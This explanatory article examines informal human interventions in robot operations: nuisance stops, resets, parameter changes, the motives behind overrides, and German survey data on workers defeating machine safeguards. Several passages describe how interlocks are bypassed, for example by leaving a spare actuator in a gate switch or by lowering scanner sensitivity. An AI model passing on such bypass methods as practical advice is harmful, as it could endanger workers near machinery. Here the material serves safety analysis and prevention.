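# Informal human overrides in robot operations and why formal oversight misses them

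## What is a human override of a robot, and when is it informal?

A human override occurs when a person replaces or blocks a decision that a robot's control system has made or would make. For example, a worker who presses the stop button on a moving delivery robot overrides its decision to keep driving. An override is one kind of intervention, which is any human action that changes what a running robot does or will do. Freeing a jammed wheel or editing a stored speed limit is also an intervention, even when it doesn't contradict a particular decision.

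Formal governance is the set of risk assessments, approvals, logs, incident reports, standards and laws through which companies and regulators try to keep the operation of such machines accountable. An intervention is informal when nobody authorised it, nobody recorded it, nobody reviewed it, or nobody updated the safety documents to reflect it. Informal interventions are often sensible and sometimes urgent, but they can leave a robot running in a condition that its safety assessment no longer describes.

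An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A driverless vehicle carrying pallets through a warehouse keeps stopping for loose plastic wrap that trails from some of the loads. These are nuisance stops, meaning stops without a real hazard. Bostelman and Shackleford's *New AGV Capabilities are Safety Driven* describes guided vehicles that stop for almost any obstacle and so halt the vehicles behind them as well. A technician pulls the wrap away and resets the vehicle. After repeated resets, the technician lowers the vehicle's sensitivity in the settings so that it stops less readily. Unlike the reset, which is over in a minute, the lower sensitivity stays in force on every later trip and applies to whatever else enters the vehicle's path.

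### The layers of control

Most robots sense, plan and move, and keep their safety functions separate from that process. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an industrial robot's control system as sensors that send data to a computer, which sends commands to the moving parts. Manuals from MiR, a Danish maker of warehouse vehicles, describe the same arrangement in a machine much like the one in the example.

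MiR's *Obstacle detection* lists laser scanners that sweep a full circle 200 mm above the floor, 3D cameras that cover the space in front, and proximity sensors for low objects near the corners. The scanners detect transparent obstacles poorly, can misread reflective ones, and may register phantom obstacles in strong direct light. Plastic wrap is often both transparent and shiny, so it may well cause erratic stops. A person acts on this first layer, sensing, by cleaning a lens, recalibrating a sensor, or switching one on or off. For instance, the proximity sensors are off by default, and the customer has to enable and calibrate them.

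Planning turns a task and the sensed surroundings into a route. In a robot that learns, a policy may do some or all of this work. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. People intervene in planning when they cancel a job, reroute the vehicle, or draw a forbidden zone on its map. MiR cautions customers against relying on such zones for safety, because the vehicle can still enter one if it has a localisation error or a blocked wheel. It calls for a physical barrier at staircases.

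Motion control converts the route into wheel speeds, steering and braking, or into joint movements on a robot arm. At this level, a person can take the controls directly. A programmer teaching an industrial arm typically steers it with a handheld unit, and OSHA notes that the arm must stay below 250 mm per second in this manual mode. The unit has an enabling device with three positions. The arm moves only while the programmer holds the device in the middle position, and stops if the programmer lets go or squeezes harder.

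Parameters are stored values, such as a speed limit or a detection threshold, that alter a robot's behaviour without new code. All the other layers contain them. Anyone with access to the menu can change one in a few seconds, and the machine looks the same afterwards.

The safety functions are a separate case because they must stop the machine whatever the planner has chosen. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots that combine learned models with physical action, argues that local force and collision protection should remain independent of the model that plans the task, and that the model should not be able to override it directly. In the ISO wording quoted by VTT, Finland's technical research centre, a safety-rated component has a prescribed safety function with a specified performance. According to MiR's *General safety precautions*, the laser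 scanners are the vehicle's only safety-rated sensors. They monitor an area around the vehicle called the protective field. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* explains that this field grows as the vehicle drives faster.

According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, the vehicle stops if its scanners detect an unexpected object in the field, and it resumes by itself once the field has been clear for 2 seconds. The technician therefore only has to pull the wrap away, without pressing a button. An emergency stop, by contrast, engages spring-applied brakes and lasts until someone has released every emergency stop button and pressed Restart. The vehicle also has an ordinary manual stop button, which has a lower reliability rating. MiR gives it a probability of dangerous failure of 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, compared with 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop.

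The risk to people therefore depends on which system the technician's "sensitivity" setting belongs to. If it is part of the navigation software, the protective field remains active and should still stop the vehicle when a person steps in front of it. But if it is part of the safety scanners' configuration, the technician has changed the function that protects people. MiR tells customers not to modify the scanner settings in the expectation that the cameras will prevent a collision. The two settings may look much alike to a technician who only wants the stops to end.

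### What people do when they intervene

The simplest interventions stop a robot or reset it. Stopping is usually the cautious choice, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot. A reset restores operation without fixing the underlying problem. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2019, when two small humanoid robots answered visitors' questions at the front desk of a university building. A rare software fault would freeze the conversation while the robot's arms kept moving, and someone from the team would come and reset it. One day nobody was near for several hours, and the team's lead returned to a frozen robot with overheating joints. The team let it cool, rebooted it and put it back to work, since a failure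 at a help desk meant little more than discarding some data. It took several more days of reading logs to find the fault and patch the software, which is a different kind of intervention with a lasting effect.

A remote person can help a robot by advising it or by taking control of it, and the two are easy to confuse. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definitions in SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still controls its own motion. In remote driving, a form of teleoperation, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Remote driving also depends on the radio link. In the paper's example, an automated car calls a remote operator to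 get it through a construction site it was not designed to handle. If the link degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the car's own system cannot safely take back control there.

Other interventions change the robot's surroundings. Before a fundraising event where they were to drive a robot across a stage about a metre high, Porfirio and a colleague had a raised lip added to the edge so that the robot's sensor could detect it. They also tuned the sensor so that it wouldn't stop the robot unnecessarily or let it roll into the audience. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes a driver who stands between a self-parking car and the soft ground around a tree so that the car turns sooner.

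Bypassing, the intervention that worries safety engineers most, means making a safeguard ineffective, either for one task or permanently. German accident insurers call this "defeating". A safeguard is either a guard, which is a physical barrier such as a fence, or a protective device such as a light curtain. Bypassing differs from muting, which OSHA defines as deactivating a presence-sensing device during part of the robot's cycle, and which can be part of the design. When MiR's vehicle mutes its protective fields, a speed monitor takes over and stops the vehicle if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s, whereas someone who tapes over a sensor puts no other protection in its place.

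Herrmann uses a narrower definition, reserving "intervention" for temporary changes after which the automated system resumes, and calling a lasting change "reconfiguration". He distinguishes six levels of intervention by the mental effort they take, from pausing a process, through taking over fine control and temporarily changing a threshold, to steering several interdependent processes at once. He derived the levels from a theory of planned action and did not test them on users. By his definition, the warehouse technician's reset is an intervention, but the lowered sensitivity is a reconfiguration. The wider definition includes both, which is useful because an intervention can easily become a reconfiguration. For example, Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic brake assistant to avoid unwanted braking near motorway entrances and sometimes fail to switch it on again,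 so a change they meant to be temporary becomes a lasting one.

### In the loop, or watching over it

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for any arrangement in which a person must act or approve, or can step in, while a system operates. *Humans in the loop*, by Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, uses it about as broadly, for any design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. These arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A robot that needs approval for each action waits, which is safe but slow, whereas a robot that a person only supervises and can interrupt carries on, so the supervisor's inattention has the same effect as consent. Herrmann associates the phrase with being able to intervene in every decision cycle, and argues that people who look after many automated processes at once will have to make do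 with occasional intervention.

*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compares three ways for two household robots to clear six pieces of trash from a room: alone, with a person's help only when they ask for it, or with a person operating them throughout. The developers also intervened when the robots collided, restoring them and putting both back at their starting positions.

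Operators must also be able to use their power to override in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that operators who may override a system will feel able to. They may fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or think themselves unqualified to challenge it. The paper covers automated decisions in general, with examples including school grading and medical advice, so it is indirect evidence about robots.

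### Four tests of informality

Whether an intervention is informal depends on the answers to four questions, and a "no" to any of them is enough.

Whether an override is informal depends partly on whether someone with the authority to approve it did so. That authority can come from a job description, a supervisor or the manufacturer's instructions, and these may conflict. MiR's *Foreseeable misuse* lists changing the safety scanners' configuration, letting untrained staff use the robot, and pressing an emergency stop when there is no emergency as misuse. A worker who presses the emergency stop to keep the robot still while removing some wrap is therefore going against the manufacturer's instructions, even if the shift leader approves.

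Whether an override is informal depends partly on whether anyone recorded it. A useful record includes more than the fact that the robot stopped. For a transfer of control, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for a record of who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the recipient actually took over. A change to the robot's settings can sometimes be detected even if nobody wrote it down. OSHA recommends monitoring the checksum of a robot's safety parameters, a short value computed from all of them, as a quick way to see whether anything has changed since the last inspection, though the checksum doesn't show why.

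An intervention is reviewed when someone later asks what caused it and whether it was right. Herrmann reasons that if drivers suppress the brake assistant at every motorway entrance, the assistant needs reconfiguring, but this only becomes apparent if someone records and compares the interventions.

Whether an override is informal depends partly on whether it is reflected in the safety documents. The central one is the risk assessment, in which people identify hazards and judge whether the measures against them are sufficient. *Risk Assessment*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, makes the choice of safety settings part of that assessment, so changing a setting changes one of its conclusions. OSHA expects a further assessment before anyone performs a new or modified task.

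Organisations join these steps through change control, a procedure under which people assess, approve, record and test a change before making it or soon after. Without it, actual practice or configuration can move gradually away from what the assessors judged safe, which is known as drift. What the law demands at each step varies by country and type of machine. In the warehouse, the same two acts can come out quite differently:

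| What happens | Authorised? | Recorded? | Reviewed? | In the safety documents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technician clears the wrap and resets the vehicle, as trained | Yes | The log shows a stop, without its cause | No | Nothing to update |
| The technician lowers the sensitivity alone on a night shift | No | The software logs the new value | No | No |
| A manager with the power to approve it agrees by phone | Yes | No | No | No |
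| An engineer files a change request, and a colleague tests the result and signs it off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the risk assessment keeps the old value |

All four cases are informal, but to different degrees. A single unreviewed reset is trivial, but fifty are a sign that something is wrong with the wrapping or the vehicle. The engineer's case may be the hardest to catch, because everyone involved followed a procedure and the paperwork looks complete.

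### Who does this work

Some employers call the people who keep robots going "robot wranglers". The word has appeared in robotics papers since at least 1986, and early on it meant someone who steadied a laboratory robot with a rope. To review how researchers now use it, Porfirio and colleagues searched four publishers' databases and the first 100 Google Scholar results in December 2025 for works containing forms of both "robot" and "wrangle". They found 1,467 records, of which 36 remained after they removed duplicates, irrelevant works and anything other than research papers.

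They used these to build a typology of who wranglers are, whether they touch the robot, and where, when and for what purpose they act. Of the eight purposes, protecting the robot or the people around it appears in 12 papers, maintaining the robot in 11, and intervening and teleoperating in eight each. Intervening is defined more narrowly here, as adjusting an action at the time it occurs. The other purposes are orchestrating, explaining, tidying up and troubleshooting. Maintenance includes re-parameterising, charging and setting up, so the warehouse technician's lowering of the sensitivity would count as routine upkeep, and the technician would probably see it that way too.

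Only four of the 36 papers describe troubleshooting, the diagnosing and fixing of defects. This surprised Porfirio and colleagues, partly because several of them have done wrangling themselves and partly because press reports equate it with solving problems. They suggest that troubleshooting is either a small part of wrangling or common but missing from the papers. They find the second explanation more plausible, based on their own experience rather than measurement. Their coding rule also lowers the count, since they credited a paper with an activity only where it explicitly tied that activity to the word "wrangling". They acknowledge that their search missed work under other names, such as "robot handler", and that warehouses and autonomous vehicles still need study.

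Undesignated wranglers, who take on the work without being given the role, are rarer still, appearing in only two of the 36 papers. Researchers disagree about whether there should be more of them. Björling and Riek, in one of the two, welcome a future in which users look after their own robots and gain control over them, while Riek and Irani, in another of the 36, stress that the labour is invisible and thankless. The review's own cases include both trained and accidental helpers. At a hat shop in Japan, local staff worked from a manual of typical errors and a remote expert handled the rest, sometimes giving them a temporary fix while searching the logs for the cause. At the Hirshhorn museum in Washington, security guards ended up protecting a humanoid robot from curious visitors, who still broke its hands. Porfirio and colleagues want future papers to specify who did such work, what they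 did, when, where and why, because other designers can learn almost nothing from a bare statement that "wrangling occurred".

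## Why do people step in when a robot behaves unexpectedly?

People step in to prevent harm, restore output or protect the robot. They also step in because the robot is slow, because false alarms have made them distrust it, or because they want to find out what is wrong. These motives overlap, and different motives can lead to actions that look the same. If a warehouse log records only that a vehicle stopped, nobody can tell later whether the technician saw a colleague's foot near the wheels or was just tired of waiting.

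Porfirio and colleagues describe several of these motives in their accounts of robots they looked after. At the Japanese hat shop, the team trained local staff to stop the robot when a child ran towards it. At the fundraising event, the operators limited their robot's time on stage so that its joints wouldn't overheat during the speech. Curiosity alone seems to be a rarer motive, but a museum educator who taught teenagers to program the same model of robot welcomed its glitches and diagnosed them in front of the class.

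Different motives for stepping in call for different remedies. A better sensor would prevent many interventions caused by distrust. It would not prevent those caused by impatience with a robot that is working correctly but slowly.

### Impatience and expertise

A robot that has paused to work out a route looks exactly like one that is stuck for a while. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, examined how people with different amounts of experience deal with this. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. The simulator, CSIRO's NavStack, included the navigation software and operator screen that a CSIRO team had used in an underground robotics competition.

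The researchers built a failure into each tunnel, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Until they intervened, they watched a recording of the robot's run, so everyone saw the same behaviour. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered without intervention.

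Of the participants, 11 were classed as novices, 11 as intermediate and five as experienced. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs: the robot was standing still, was close to a wall or was going back over ground it had already covered. Intermediate and experienced users waited until the robot was closer to failing. When the robot was stuck against a wall, one intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Experienced users could also be impatient. One who had intervened for efficiency admitted afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself.

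The area covered after the novices' early interventions did not differ significantly from what the robot covered alone (p = 0.13, meaning that chance could fairly easily produce such a gap). Experienced and intermediate users did better than both the novices and the unaided robot (p < 0.001). In the third tunnel, however, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. It ran into no serious trouble there until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed.

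Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they would help. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Most participants, especially novices, preferred a robot that asks for help.

The study had only five experienced users, and the researchers grouped participants after the experiment, based on how they described their own background. The statistical tests also appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences are probably less certain than the p-values indicate. The finding that novices intervene early is plausible, but it needs to be tested again with more people and a real robot.

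People who train robots have also found reasons to wait. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a paper on robots that learn by trial and error, advises human supervisors to let an attempt time out if the arm wanders off in an unrelated direction but stays within its safety limits. Letting the robot explore often worked better than frequent guidance. The developers concede, though, that operators cannot follow this procedure strictly in practice.

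### What automation leaves to the supervisor

Giving supervisors more experience than the novices had may not be enough, because years of watching a machine do not necessarily make someone good at taking over from it. Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*, using process plants and aircraft cockpits as examples. By an irony she meant a result directly opposite to the one expected. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them every task the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators still have to notice when the automation has failed and then take over, which is often harder than the work it replaced.

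Bainbridge argued that automation also makes people worse at this remaining work. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information.

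Monitoring is itself difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. She noted that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot reliably check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

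Her paper also suggests that operators may have a motive to step in even when nothing is wrong. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She related this to the importance of skill, arguing that people who keep their skills know they can take over, while those who only monitor have a boring job with great responsibility. She also quoted Sinaiko's earlier observation that operators left decisions to the computer when their workload was light and overrode it much more often when the workload was heavy, which conflicts with some designers' expectation that automation helps most when people are busy.

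Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either at the real controls during each shift or on a simulator. She thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most spending on training. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea of irony to remedies such as training and written procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Neither paper measures how often interventions go wrong. Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, mostly of plants and aircraft, so its relevance to robots depends on how similar the supervisor's job is. A person watching a dozen warehouse vehicles on a screen seems to be in much the same position.

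### Distrust after false alarms

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. "Use" means that operators choose to switch it on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, for example by failing to monitor it, and "disuse" is neglecting or underusing it. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate a task without properly considering how this will affect the people who work with the system.

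Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. What MiR lists as misuse can be disuse in Lee and See's sense, as when customers change the safety scanners' configuration because they no longer trust the scanners.

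Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace them to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs. In an invented example, 10,000 objects come near the warehouse vehicle's path, and 10 of them are real hazards. A detector that catches 99% of the hazards and wrongly reacts to 2% of the harmless objects will stop the vehicle about 10 times for hazards and about 200 times for harmless objects. Roughly 95% of the stops are unnecessary, although the detector is quite accurate on both kinds of object.

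Making the detector less sensitive reduces nuisance stops, but most stops may still be false. If it now reacts to 0.5% of 10,000 harmless objects and catches only 90% of 10 hazards, the vehicle makes 50 nuisance stops and nine justified ones, and fails to stop for one hazard. The technician's job is much easier, but about 85% of the stops are still false.

A technician who has seen 20 nuisance stops in a row is right to expect that the next one will be false. The danger is that the technician will act on that expectation without checking, or change a setting so that these stops no longer happen. How far people go is hard to predict because, as Parasuraman and Riley note, trust, workload and risk interact, and individuals differ widely.

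### The wish for some control

People may also intervene because they dislike having no say. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with forecasts rather than robots. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned more money for more accurate forecasts.

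In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and 73% did so when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment, which hardly mattered as long as people could make some change. Of those who could change nothing, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles.

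A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this preference lasted with experience. Participants made 10 forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, then chose a method for 10 more. Those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied, and 30% of them later chose to use it unadjusted, compared with 12% of those who had never been able to adjust it. In the second round, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). Those who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods in this round, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

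The adjustments thus did little for accuracy, but being allowed to make them persuaded people to keep using a model that forecast better than they did. Similarly, a worker who has an approved way to slow a robotic vehicle or send it around a blocked aisle might be less tempted to find an unapproved one. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, and their participants risked only a small bonus. Even a small change to a robot's detection threshold might cause harm, unlike a two-percentile change to a test forecast.

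### Reset or repair

The simplest reason people step in is to get the robot working again. The help-desk robot that kept freezing went back to work unrepaired, even after its joints had overheated, because students nearby could usually reset it quickly. Porfirio and colleagues explain that the team's lead judged this less trouble than withdrawing the robot to fix the fault.

The help-desk study doesn't report how long a reset or the repair took, but invented figures can show the reasoning. Suppose the robot needs three resets a week at five minutes each, and finding and fixing the fault takes 24 hours of work. Resetting takes 15 minutes a week and the repair takes 1,440 minutes, so the repair saves time only after 1,440 ÷ 15 = 96 weeks. The deployment lasted about a month, in which resets would take one hour in total, so only a repair of less than an hour would have been worthwhile. The person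 in front of the frozen robot also makes the choice one reset at a time, comparing five minutes with 24 hours, so resetting seems better each time.

The answer changes once other costs are included. Suppose that each freeze also delays three other people by 10 minutes, and that one freeze in 100 goes unnoticed long enough to cause damage that takes 40 hours to put right. The delays add 90 minutes a week and the damage adds 72 minutes a week on average:

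| Costs included | Weekly cost of resetting | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the person who resets the robot | 15 minutes | 96 weeks |
| The same, plus other people's time | 105 minutes | About 14 weeks |
| The same, plus expected damage | 177 minutes | About 8 weeks |

The effect of losing diagnostic information is harder to estimate. A reset can erase the frozen state that might have revealed the cause, and if nobody notes when the robot froze and what it was doing, whoever investigates has almost no evidence to work from. If two minutes of notes per reset would halve the repair time to 12 hours, the break-even point falls to about four weeks.

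The person who presses the button may see only the first row of the table. Most of the remaining downsides affect other people, who may never learn that there is a choice to make, particularly where staff have reasons to keep quiet about resets. The same people plan very differently when the stakes are obvious. Before the fundraising event, where donors and a live broadcast audience would have seen any failure, the lead and a colleague spent about 10 hours preparing for four and a half minutes of teleoperation.

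### Error or skill?

Companies should discourage intervention if it is mostly error and make it easier if it is mostly skill. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) comes closest to testing this directly, because it compares what people did with what the robot would have done at the same moment. Eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three object-handling tasks, and took over with a hand controller when they saw fit. For each task, the researchers trained a separate reference system to estimate how far the arm was from success at every step.

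People tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps, rather than in response to single bad actions. By the reference system's estimates, the robot's choices were about as good when people took over as at other times. The instructions may partly explain this pattern, since the protocol was to intervene when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. A predictor based on stalled progress identified 61% of the moments of intervention in data it had not seen, compared with 45% for one based on bad actions. But people were intervening at only 17.5% of the moments the stalled-progress predictor flagged, so stalled progress is far from a complete explanation.

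The corrections were of mixed quality. The human action was better than the robot's in between 51.8% and 69.9% of cases. On average, the arm needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish after a correcting action as it would have after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times when people demonstrated a task in advance. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from the goal than when the person took control.

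That 30.1% is not quite an error rate, because the reference system measures distance along the routes to success that it has learned. A person who backs the gripper away to grasp from the other side may therefore score as going backwards. Teegavarapu and colleagues think some of the gap between human corrections and the robot's final behaviour reflects different but workable strategies.

These results suggest that intervention is a mix of skill and error rather than mostly one or the other. People can be right that a robot is making no progress and still correct it badly. In Jiang and colleagues' first tunnel, novices and intermediates recognised that the robot needed help but then directed it into a narrow passage. Noticing a problem and solving it are separate abilities, so a company could reasonably let everyone stop a robot or call for help while reserving direct control for people who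 practise it.

Some errors also depend more on what people can see than on how able they are. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked alongside robots. They concluded that gaps between what operators know and what they need to know at that moment lead to missed, delayed, unnecessary and faulty actions. Interviews can identify such causes but cannot show how common they are.

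Both experiments also used robots that failed often, one by design and the other because it was still learning. The experiments therefore can't show how often people interrupt a mature robot that is working properly, which is where impatience and distrust would do the most harm. No one was in physical danger, so they also provide almost no evidence about interventions that prevent injury. Such interventions are also hard to study afterwards, because a worker who stops a vehicle in time leaves no accident to investigate and perhaps no record.

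## How often are machine safeguards bypassed, and with what results?

Safety staff in German companies estimate that workers bypass safeguards on about a quarter of machines. Workers usually do this for one task and restore the safeguard afterwards. The estimate covers all kinds of machinery, so evidence about robots in particular has to come from records of deaths and injuries. The people in these records could lose a finger or be killed, unlike the volunteers who supervised simulated robots.

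### The German survey of 2020 to 2022

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024 by DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals or safety delegates. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they worked for or supervised, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. DGUV considers permanent bypasses especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know about them, such as a worker on the next shift who opens a gate and expects the machine to stop.

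The estimates varied widely between respondents and between industries. The average was 39.6% of machines in wood and metal firms and 22.4% in the chemical industry. It was also higher in firms with fewer than 50 employees (37.1%) than in large ones (23.1%).

Workers bypass some safeguards much more than others. Of the respondents, 45.4% said workers frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, such as interlocked gates, which stop the machine when opened. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for protective devices, such as light barriers, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance.

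Defeating an interlock can be very easy. Many gate switches work with a separate actuator, a small part on the gate that operates the switch when the gate closes. If a worker leaves an actuator in the switch, the machine runs as if the gate were closed. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, explains that a worker can order a spare actuator or unscrew the one on the gate. Switch makers supply single-use screws to prevent removal, but machine makers usually don't fit them.

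When asked which tasks lead to bypassing most often, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. These tasks often require someone to watch the machine move or to move it precisely, and the safeguard obstructs this work if the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do it.

Manufacturers' own staff also bypass safeguards. Of the respondents, 21.3% had seen this happen in their companies, and only 31.1% could rule it out. It occurred mostly during installation, test operation and commissioning. Several respondents added that fitters had explained how to bypass a safeguard, or that the machine had arrived with substitute actuators. The guide for manufacturers prohibits service staff from bypassing safeguards because customers may conclude that the machine cannot run without the bypass. Yet it acknowledges that fitters work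 in danger zones during commissioning, before the safeguards there are operational.

### Firms where managers know

Just over half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had known about a bypassed safeguard in their company, and only 16.9% answered with a clear "no". Why managers who know say nothing is a separate question, but DGUV did compare firms where superiors tolerated bypassing with firms where they did not:

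| | Bypassing tolerated | Bypassing not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with bypassed safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently bypassed safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident caused by bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on safety. This is plausible, since a worker whose supervisor ignores a taped switch has little reason to remove the tape. But the comparison does not prove it. DGUV inferred tolerance from answers about whether a superior had been aware of a bypass, and that awareness could be a result of bypasses and accidents rather than a cause. A superior is more likely to come across a bypassed machine in a firm that has many, and will almost certainly find out about a bypass after an accident.

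Company size could also explain part of the gap. Small firms have more bypassed machines, and their managers are more likely to know about them (59.1%, compared with 45% in large firms). The accident figures are based on whether respondents said an accident had ever happened in their company or the companies they supervised, so they are not rates in the usual sense. A consultant who has overseen 20 firms for 15 years has had far more chances to say yes than a newcomer at one firm.

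The overall figure of 27.2% also warrants caution. DGUV recruited respondents openly, through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, and people who worry about bypassing may have been more likely to answer. Respondents gave estimates from experience, and nobody inspected the machines. The average of such estimates can also differ from the share of all machines with bypassed safeguards. Suppose one respondent's workshop has bypassed safeguards on 5 of 10 machines, and another's factory on 20 of 200. The average of 50% and 10% is 30%, but the true share is 25 out of 210, or about 12%.

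### The 37% from 2006

The best-known earlier figure comes from a German project in which safety experts estimated that workers had bypassed 37% of protective devices in metalworking firms, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the project as covering about 1,000 experts and 200 machines, but these were two separate surveys. The 37% estimate comes from the expert survey, in which 940 safety experts filled in a short questionnaire, mainly at the insurers' training centres (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, 2006).

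In the second survey, inspectors documented 202 bypasses that they had discovered or that staff had pointed out, and asked the operators for their views. These cases help explain why bypassing happens, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is. Some machines had operating modes that operators could not use without a bypass. Operators rated the resulting danger much lower than the inspectors did. Most of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, so DGUV ruled out obsolete technology as the explanation.

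Lüken and colleagues counted protective devices, whereas the later survey counted machines, so 37% and 27.2% can't be read as a fall of ten percentage points in about 15 years. If ten robot cells have four safeguards each, and five of the cells have one bypassed gate, then 50% of the machines are affected but only 12.5% of the safeguards (5 out of 40). The insurers' own press statement confused the two measures as early as 2006, when it applied the 37% to machines.

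The two surveys also cover different industries. The first covered metalworking, and the closest later figure, 39.6% in wood and metal firms, is slightly higher than the first survey's 37%. When DGUV asked about the trend directly, 57.3% of respondents thought bypassing had become less common over ten years, 24.2% saw no change and 18.5% thought it had increased. The majority may well be right, but the two surveys cannot confirm a decline.

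### Estimating the incentive to bypass

A company doesn't have to wait until it finds a taped switch, because it can estimate in advance where workers will be tempted. DGUV's institute developed a method for this, which is now part of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards. The current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which covers how to design and select interlocks and how to minimise foreseeable ways of defeating them. The institute also offers the method as a free web application, described in DGUV's *MaSeM*. The assessment works roughly as follows:

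1. Someone who knows the machine lists its operating modes, its safeguards and every task that people perform in the area each safeguard protects. Rare tasks such as clearing faults belong on the list too.
2. For each task and mode, the assessor asks whether a worker can do the job while the safeguard is working. If not, there is a strong incentive to bypass it.
3. If the job is possible, the assessor grades what the worker would gain from a bypass, such as higher output or a better view.
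4. The answers give an incentive for each task, and the designer changes the machine or its operating modes where the incentive is high.

An invented robot cell can illustrate this. A robot arm lifts boxes from a conveyor behind a fence, and its gate has an interlock. A box gets crushed in the gripper and the robot stops. Clearing the jam involves at least three tasks, and the incentive is different for each:

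| Task | Possible with the interlock working? | Gain from bypassing | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out the crushed box | Yes, with the gate open and the robot stopped | Avoids a shutdown and restart | Rises with the number of jams |
| Move the gripper clear of the conveyor | Only if the cell has a slow manual mode for use with the gate open | Control of the arm from close by | Low with such a mode, high without |
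| Watch the next few lifts to find the cause | Not from inside, because automatic mode needs a closed gate | A close view of the gripper | High, unless a window or camera gives the same view |

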